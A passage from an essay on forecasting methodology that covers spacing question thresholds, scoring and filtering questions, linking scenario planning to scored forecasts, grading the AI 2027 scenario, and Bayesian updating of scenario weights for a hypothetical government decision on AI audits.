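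On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code and that two organisations in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day. The panel had forecast the chances by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and the proof came more than a year before the first date.

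If the question had asked whether the prize would be awarded, it couldn't have resolved "yes" before late 2028, even though someone tracking what AI can do would have learned nearly everything relevant in November 2026. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar, and at least two more years must pass before anyone can win the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that the institute's evaluation will remain "unhurried" and that acceptance should come from human understanding.

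Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. Organisers should collect conditional forecasts while a question is still open, because it would help to know what those people had expected such a proof to mean before it happened.

### Spacing the thresholds

Thresholds should be far enough apart that one result is unlikely to settle every question. Question-writers often set them close to the median forecast, where the answer seems most uncertain. If the panel had asked whether the programming score would pass 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, one model would have settled all four questions. With thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, three would have remained open. The highest threshold should be above what the most optimistic forecasters expect. Here, the top quarter of superforecasters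 expected at least 60% by 2030.

For quantities without an upper limit, it makes more sense to set each threshold at a multiple of the previous one. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, AI will pass thresholds of four and eight hours only four months apart, but thresholds of four and 32 hours a year apart.

The answers in such a series overlap, since a score above 60% is also above 40%. But forecasters read the background only once, so the series takes little more work than a single question. The advisers could review the series every three months and replace any threshold that has become almost certain to be passed.

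### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes often ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is (whether more work would make progress), and how neglected it is. Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, describes an automated pipeline that applies these criteria to forecasting questions. Language models read research papers, propose questions and score each one from 0 to 100 on six criteria:

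| Criterion | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.25 | Whether the answer would change policy or spending |
| Neglectedness | 0.25 | How little research, data or forecasting already covers the question |
| Tractability | 0.20 | Whether past cases and data make a meaningful forecast possible |
| Soon | 0.10 | How soon the question resolves |
| Sudden | 0.10 | Whether the outcome is a single event, not a gradual trend |
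| Sharp | 0.10 | Whether the outcome could come without warning |

The last three come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which uses them to identify risks that need early attention. The pipeline multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and keeps questions that total at least 60. It allows at most three questions per topic and then removes duplicates. Further checks look for ambiguity and for cases where a question would break down.

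It produced 16 finished questions from papers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, AI governance and the automation of AI research. Hillebrandt says there were more than 300 candidates, though the counts listed for individual projects add up to 122. A full run costs about $15 to $30. The questions don't resolve until late 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how good the forecasts are. Nobody has tested whether the scoring picks informative questions either.

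A serious weakness of the formula is that it can rank unimportant questions above important ones. A question with zero importance and full marks on everything else gets 75 points, enough to pass the filter and qualify for the most intensive research. A question with full marks for importance, 60 for tractability and 20 for everything else gets only 48, so the pipeline drops it. Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness would prevent this, because a zero on any of them would make the total zero.

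Neglect matters because a new forecast of an important question adds more when there are few good forecasts already. If a thousand people are betting on a question, the advisers can easily follow the market price, and should spend their own forecasters' time on other questions. But neglect alone doesn't make a question worth forecasting. Nobody needs a forecast of how many of the five developers will change their logos in 2027, even though probably nobody has made one.

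To estimate neglect, the advisers could search for existing questions on the same subject and count how many people have forecast each one. Counting only the questions can be misleading. When McCaslin and colleagues collected platform questions for comparison, they left out Manifold questions with fewer than 50 traders because many were duplicates or of poor quality.

The finished wording also needs checking, because turning a new idea into something measurable can produce a familiar question. McCaslin rated how new both the experts' ideas about alignment and the finished questions were. The averages were similar, at 0.67 and 0.71 out of 1, but the two ratings matched for only about 40% of the questions.

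Software can find questions with similar wording, but similar wording is only a rough guide to whether their answers overlap. On a loose setting, Hillebrandt's text comparison flagged 82 pairs, nearly all false alarms caused by stock phrases such as "by December 31, 2027". A stricter setting found two real duplicates among the 16 questions. Neither setting could detect that a jump in insurance claims and a new insurance exclusion would usually happen together.

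### Keeping a place for questions that score badly

Scores favour questions that are easy to measure, so some organisers reserve places for those that are harder to measure. When McCaslin and colleagues chose 13 questions from their first round, they reserved some places for questions that one group rated highly, that both groups found informative, or that seemed likely to reduce the groups' disagreement.

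The expert panel even includes some questions that it will never resolve. One is how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale from "technology of the month" to an event that changes the fate of the planet. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", like the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave 22%. Because nobody can score the answers, the organisers offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful and informative explanations.

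A strict cutoff will exclude some good questions by accident, because ratings are unreliable. Some important forecasts also can't be scored, however they are worded. For example, the audit decision depends on the risk with audits and the risk without them, but once the government decides, only one of those situations will occur. If the advisers left out every question that can't be scored, they would lose the comparison they most need.

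The case against is that people have little reason to be careful when nobody will check their answers. Someone can say 90% to make a point and lose nothing. Prizes for explanations help, but they may reward persuasive writing more than good judgment. And if anyone can keep a low-scoring question in the set by calling it important, the reserved places may go to the questions favored by the most influential people.

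Whether to keep a question should depend on why it scored badly. If the raters were rushed or confused, they can rate it again. A disaster that almost certainly won't happen by the deadline doesn't need regular forecasts, only someone watching for it. The reserved places are best for questions that matter to the decision and that no measurable question can adequately replace.

The advisers could give their eighth place to the comparison between the risks with and without audits. They should report these forecasts separately from the ones they can score, and ask forecasters which steps they expect audits to change. If forecasters name an observable step, such as how quickly developers fix reported flaws, the advisers can write a question about it and score the forecasts.

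## Linking scenarios to scored forecasts

Once the government's advisers have chosen their questions, they will receive forecasts one at a time, each on a narrow subject. Their four scenarios differ in how well containment works and who runs the most capable agents, and the advisers need a way to tell which one is becoming more likely. Tetlock suggested question clusters for this purpose in 2015. Nobody had built them on a large scale then, but a few organisations have since tried.

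### From scenarios to clusters

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock argued in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that scenarios cover too many futures for officials to act on, while a single forecast covers too little to guide a large decision. They proposed writing the scenarios first, then giving each one a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would be early signs of it. The questions in a cluster should be varied so that analysts don't rely on one misleading sign. As forecasts change and questions resolve, analysts revise the scenarios and write new clusters.

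Their example used four futures for China in 2050 that RAND had written: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Three questions were to give early notice of a triumphant China:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's international television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America?

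US intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres, since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock saw two main advantages in clusters of forecasting questions. Exact wording makes it harder for people who have imagined a scenario to see evidence of it everywhere. Forecasts can also change before anything happens. If forecasters raised the chance of China taking a Taiwanese-held island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would learn something useful while Taiwan still held the island.

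The example also shows that a cluster can easily be uninformative. The first two questions both resolved "no", which was very likely in all four futures. Suppose growth above 10% had a 3% chance if China was heading for triumph and a 0.5% chance otherwise. A "no" then lowers the odds of triumph by only about 2.5%. Scoblic and Tetlock knew that choosing signs is hard, and cited a study of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events of their time would matter.

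### Foretell's three futures

Foretell, a forecasting website run by CSET, put a simplified version of the proposal into practice. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three scenarios for 2025:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions between the US and China rise, the AI industry booms, and it is deeply divided from the Pentagon.
- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall and the industry booms, with a remote, global workforce.
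- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise, the economy worsens, and the industry relies more on defence money.

They broke each scenario into predictors, found measures for each predictor, and asked about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict the measures. They then compared the crowd's forecast with a projection from past data:

Trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

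For example, the crowd expected trade between the US and China to be $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 in the direction of higher tension. The table shows the results for Domestic & Securitized:

| Predictor | Measures and their trend departures | Average | What the scenario requires | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
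| US-China tensions | Less trade (0.9), fewer US visas for exceptionally able Chinese people (1.1), worse American opinion of China (0.5), more Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0) | 0.6 | A rise | Yes |
| Pentagon investment in AI research | Contracts (0.4), grants (0) | 0.2 | A rise | Yes |
| Commercial investment in AI research | Big technology companies' revenue (0.3), private fundraising (0.3), machine learning job postings (0) | 0.2 | A fall | No |
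| Skilled migration | Skilled-worker visas at big technology companies (−0.3) | −0.3 | A fall | Yes |
| Remote technology work | Remote software jobs (5.2) | 5.2 | No rise | No |

Page and colleagues concluded that the scenarios Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance were close in likelihood. The first two predictors couldn't distinguish between them because both scenarios require tensions and Pentagon investment to rise.

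They decided not to calculate a single score for each scenario, because with so few measures it would have magnified errors in choosing and weighting them. This was wise. Averaging the departures in their figures, with the sign reversed wherever a scenario requires the opposite, gives 0.33 for Tense Economic-Security Balance, −0.86 for Domestic & Securitized and 0.86 for Virtually Integrated. Virtually Integrated, the scenario with falling tensions, would have scored highest almost entirely because the pandemic had led software engineers to work remotely.

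Another weakness of trend departure is that a measure following a steep upward trend scores zero, even though a boom may look like steady, fast growth.

By 2025 the AI industry was booming and US-China tensions were high, so Tense Economic-Security Balance came closest. This was a single success with three scenarios to choose from, and informed people might have guessed it without a crowd. CSET also compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from historical data on the first 16 measures to resolve, and the crowd did better (*Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*). However, some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

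### INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

CSET reports that in January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions. A research laboratory at the University of Maryland ran INFER, which used a procedure called issue decomposition. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the steps. Analysts start with a broad strategic issue and list the drivers that affect it directly. They divide large drivers into sub-drivers, choose signals that show how each one is moving, and write forecasting questions about the signals. For the audits, one chain might run from damage by AI agents, to how well developers contain those agents, to how quickly developers fix known holes, to the share of reported holes they fix within 30 days.

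After the forecasts come in, the analysts combine them into a dashboard, a report or an index for senior officials, using experts' views of how the parts interact. They call this step recomposition. Foretell had not completed it, and it depends heavily on the experts' judgment.

RAND took over the platform in 2024 and said it wanted to build the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions, an aim it repeated in May 2025 (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons, and 298 of those questions were scored (RAND Forecasting Initiative). Forecasters gave written reasons for about nine in ten forecasts.

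In its archive, RAND gives no reason for the closure. It says the forecasts informed its research and policy analysis but doesn't name a government decision that they changed. No such decision appears to be on public record, which fits what Spokojny found about earlier tournaments, though confidential uses are possible. The archive has the leaderboards and scored questions, but its list of preserved material doesn't include the decompositions. Without them, outsiders can check whether the crowd was accurate but not how informative the questions were about the issues behind them.

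### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus published a fuller method called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** Project managers, subject experts and the officials who will use the results agree on the issue, the aims and the timetable.
2. **Decomposition.** The team writes scenarios and breaks them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. It turns the signals into forecasting questions and filters these by value of information (VOI).
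3. **Forecasting map.** The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers and decides which to ask first. The map can also reveal a driver with no questions.
4. **Reintegration and tracking.** The team uses the forecasts, and the reasons people give for them, to revise the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, the team re-examines its assumptions.
5. **Resolution and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers on the revised scenarios at a point in the planning cycle when they can still act, then begins again.

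The method's main additions to issue decomposition are that it explicitly starts from scenarios, filters questions by VOI and plans a return to the scenarios. RAND and Metaculus call the method exploratory, and there seems to be no published trial of it. A fair trial would give several teams the same issue. Half would use the full method, and the others would write questions directly. Officials who didn't know which method each team had used could then judge the briefings, and the forecasts could be scored later.

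The fourth step is probably the hardest, because somebody has to decide how far a given forecast should change a scenario.

### Three ways to add numbers

There are three main ways to combine probabilities with scenarios:

| Method | Question for the audit advisers | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability for each scenario | How likely is it that containment falls behind while a few large developers run the best agents? | Officials can compare the scenarios at once | Somebody must later judge which scenario happened |
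| Indicators for each scenario | Will the outside tester get past three developers by September 2027? | Answers arrive early, and forecasters can be scored | The link from indicator to scenario is a judgment |
| Outcomes conditional on a scenario | If containment falls behind, how likely is $10 billion of damage? | It shows how much each scenario matters | Only forecasts for the scenario that happens can be scored |

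The first method works only if each probability covers a whole corner of the grid, not just the detailed story that illustrates it. Even then, people may dispute which corner the world ended up in, so the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about a future vote.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) combined the third method with the first in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios closely resemble the expert panel's and describe what AI can do by 2030, whether or not businesses have adopted it. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

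An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. Yet the median growth forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, not far above the usual baselines of 1.7% to 2.0%.

The conditional forecasts show effects that are not visible in that figure. If progress was rapid, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. These are large changes, though the US has seen comparable figures before. Economists' overall growth forecasts were close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more.

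Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. For example, suppose two economists both expect 2.3% growth without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.7%. If they instead agree on a 20% chance, and still expect 2.3% growth without rapid progress, but expect 3% and 8% with it, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 3.4%.

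Another benchmark forecast would do little to settle the economists' disagreement. A better question to forecast might be how much output per worker will rise in customer service firms in the two years after AI passes a certain test, because it is about the effects of a given level of AI ability.

The study also included questions about how six policies would affect growth and employment, overall and under rapid progress. These questions are close to what the audit advisers need, because a policy can be useful in one scenario and pointless in another.

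### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also write one detailed scenario, instead of comparing several, and see how closely events follow it. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known example. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding and then builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland said at the time that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

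The AI 2027 scenario contains many claims with dates and numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other claims were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

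They used the result to shift the story's dates. Its final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the acceleration begins in late 2027 and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. When they also allowed for an expected slowdown in computing and hiring, the dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

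The grade depends on many choices, however:

- **Weighting.** Seven of the 15 measured predictions were about computing power. The 65% gives each category equal weight. Giving each prediction equal weight instead produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.
- **Starting points.** The writers later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Progress from the true, lower starting point therefore looked slower than it was, which AI Futures Project said had "arguably" made the grade too harsh.
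- **Leniency.** *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. But the SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.
- **Unclear cases.** *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026, which is 51%. Another 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Leaving those out raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%.
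- **Matching.** The tracker counted the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as about a year early, because it matched the model to a fictional one from early 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also compared the model's hacking with a passage about late 2025, which would make it late.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The new estimate left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Removing the SWE-bench miss probably helped the grade, though the update also dropped some predictions about computing, which had mostly been on pace. By November, the six forecasters cited earlier all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, so the story's original dates no longer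 look so early.

A single figure for pace assumes that events are following the story's path and differ only in speed, so it can't correct for an event that may never happen. The assumption seems roughly right for coding, but it is wrong for China, which in the story merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026. The August update calls that section "more of a miss", and FutureSearch also noted China's absence.

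The early details also say fairly little about the ending. Many people who expected AI to improve quickly at coding didn't expect superintelligence to follow. Suppose someone gives the ending a 20% chance. They think a grade as good as this one had a 60% chance if the ending is on its way and a 40% chance if it isn't. The grade should then raise their estimate to 27%:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

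The 40% is the hard number to estimate, because there was no competing scenario to compare with *AI 2027*. If *AI 2027* had included a second scenario in which AI progress stalls, with figures for the same dates, readers could now see which scenario was closer to what happened on each measure, and whether the measures distinguished the two.

### Updating the audit scenarios

The advisers have four rivals, so they can use Bayes' rule to update the weight they give each one:

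New weight = old weight × chance of the answer in that scenario ÷ the same product added up over all scenarios

Suppose two questions resolve "yes" in 2027. On the first, agents running on computers that the five largest developers don't control account for more than half of recorded intrusions. On the second, the outside tester gets past three developers. Before either answer, the advisers wrote down how likely each "yes" would be in each scenario:

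| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of "yes" on intrusions | Chance the tester succeeds | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers, containment keeps pace | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Thousands of operators, containment keeps pace | 30% | 80% | 5% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Few developers, containment falls behind | 10% | 20% | 80% | 1.6% | 16% |
| Thousands of operators, containment falls behind | 10% | 80% | 80% | 6.4% | 66% |

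Dividing each product by the total of 9.7% gives the new weights. The old weights imply a 20% chance that the tester succeeds, which matches the advisers' earlier forecast.

Suppose they put the chance of $10 billion of damage at 3%, 4%, 33% and 40% in the four scenarios, in the order of the table. After the two "yes" answers, their overall estimate rises from 10% to 32%. If the intrusions question had resolved "no", the estimate would have risen to 27%, which isn't very different. But the third scenario, in which audits of large developers are clearly worth having, would then have had 62% of the weight. With two "yes" answers it has only 16%, and the government should look for measures that reach thousands of operators.

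An ordinary ranking would have placed the intrusions question low, because its VOI for the $10 billion question is only 0.4% of the maximum. VOI can also measure how much a question would reduce uncertainty about which of the four scenarios is right. By that measure, the intrusions question scores 16%, not far below the containment crux at 21%. A team that filters questions by VOI should therefore first decide which uncertainty it wants to reduce.

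The advisers can adjust the scenario weights before a question resolves. Leaving the intrusions question aside, the two scenarios in which containment falls behind will together have a weight of 80% if the tester succeeds and 5% if it fails. If forecasters now raise the tester's chance of success from 20% to 50%, the advisers can average those two weights, weighted by the chances of success and failure, and raise the combined weight from 20% to about 43%. Once the question resolves, they should replace this adjustment with the one for the actual result, because adding the two together would count the same evidence twice.

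Similar double counting occurs if the two signals are related for a reason the scenarios leave out. A new hacking technique, for instance, could help both the tester and the agents outside the large developers' control. The results are also sensitive to the guesses in the table. If the tester had a 20% chance of success even where containment was keeping pace, the last scenario would end up at 43% instead of 66%.

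### An event that fits none of the scenarios

Suppose that in October 2027, thousands of AI purchasing agents owned by different companies start reacting to one another's orders. Within an hour they buy most of a country's stock of several medicines, and hospitals lose $3 billion. Containment works, in that every agent stays on computers it has permission to use. It also makes little difference who runs the agents.

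The advisers might think such an event had a 1% chance in each of their four scenarios. Bayes' rule only compares the scenarios on the list, so it would then leave all four weights unchanged and couldn't show that the list is incomplete.

One remedy is to set aside some weight for "none of these" from the start. Suppose the advisers had given it 10%, and guess that an event this strange had a 10% chance if their scenarios were missing something important. Its weight then rises to 53%:

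(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 53%

The 10% guesses are crude, so the exact result means little, but a jump this large is a good reason to revisit the drivers. The advisers had asked whether agents would stay under their developers' control. They now need a driver for how agents with full permission affect each other, scenarios in which this goes well and badly, and new questions. One might be whether a regulator will blame interacting AI agents for a shortage or a trading halt by the end of 2028. They also have to reconsider the ultimate question, which doesn't count this damage because no agent was outside its developer's control.

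### What the numbers can leave out

Some parts of a scenario are much easier to measure than others, and a cluster of questions can end up favouring those parts. Deep division between the Pentagon and the AI industry was central to one of Foretell's scenarios, but the 2020 paper had no measure of it yet. CSET later tried to use interviews to help break that relationship into forecastable parts. FutureSearch recounts that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, that the defence secretary designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, and that a federal judge then blocked the designation. A count of contracts would have been easy to measure, but it would have shown the relationship improving shortly before it broke down.

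The advisers can reduce this problem by marking each important sentence of a scenario if the sentence has no indicator. Somebody who knows the subject should review the marked sentences every few months and write a short judgment, even if nobody can score it. If most of a scenario has no indicators, the advisers shouldn't put much trust in its weight.

Many scenario planners worry instead that once scenarios have probabilities, officials will prepare only for the most likely one. Page and colleagues do say that as one scenario becomes more probable, policy should target it more and hedge less against the others. They also left out a fourth future, with falling tensions and a declining AI industry, because experts thought it unlikely. That may have been reasonable for a pilot, but it meant no forecast could bring the scenario back into consideration.

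The objection is strongest when the unlikely scenarios are the dangerous ones. Before any signal resolved, the advisers gave 20% of the weight to the two scenarios in which containment falls behind. Those two accounted for 7.3 of the 10 percentage points of risk, so an official who planned only for scenarios weighted above 10% would have ignored nearly three-quarters of the risk.

The advisers can prevent this without withholding the probabilities, by showing officials each scenario's share of the risk next to its weight. The first scenario had half the weight and 15% of the risk, while the third had a tenth of the weight and 33% of the risk. The government could then require a basic response plan for any scenario with at least a tenth of the risk, however unlikely it is.
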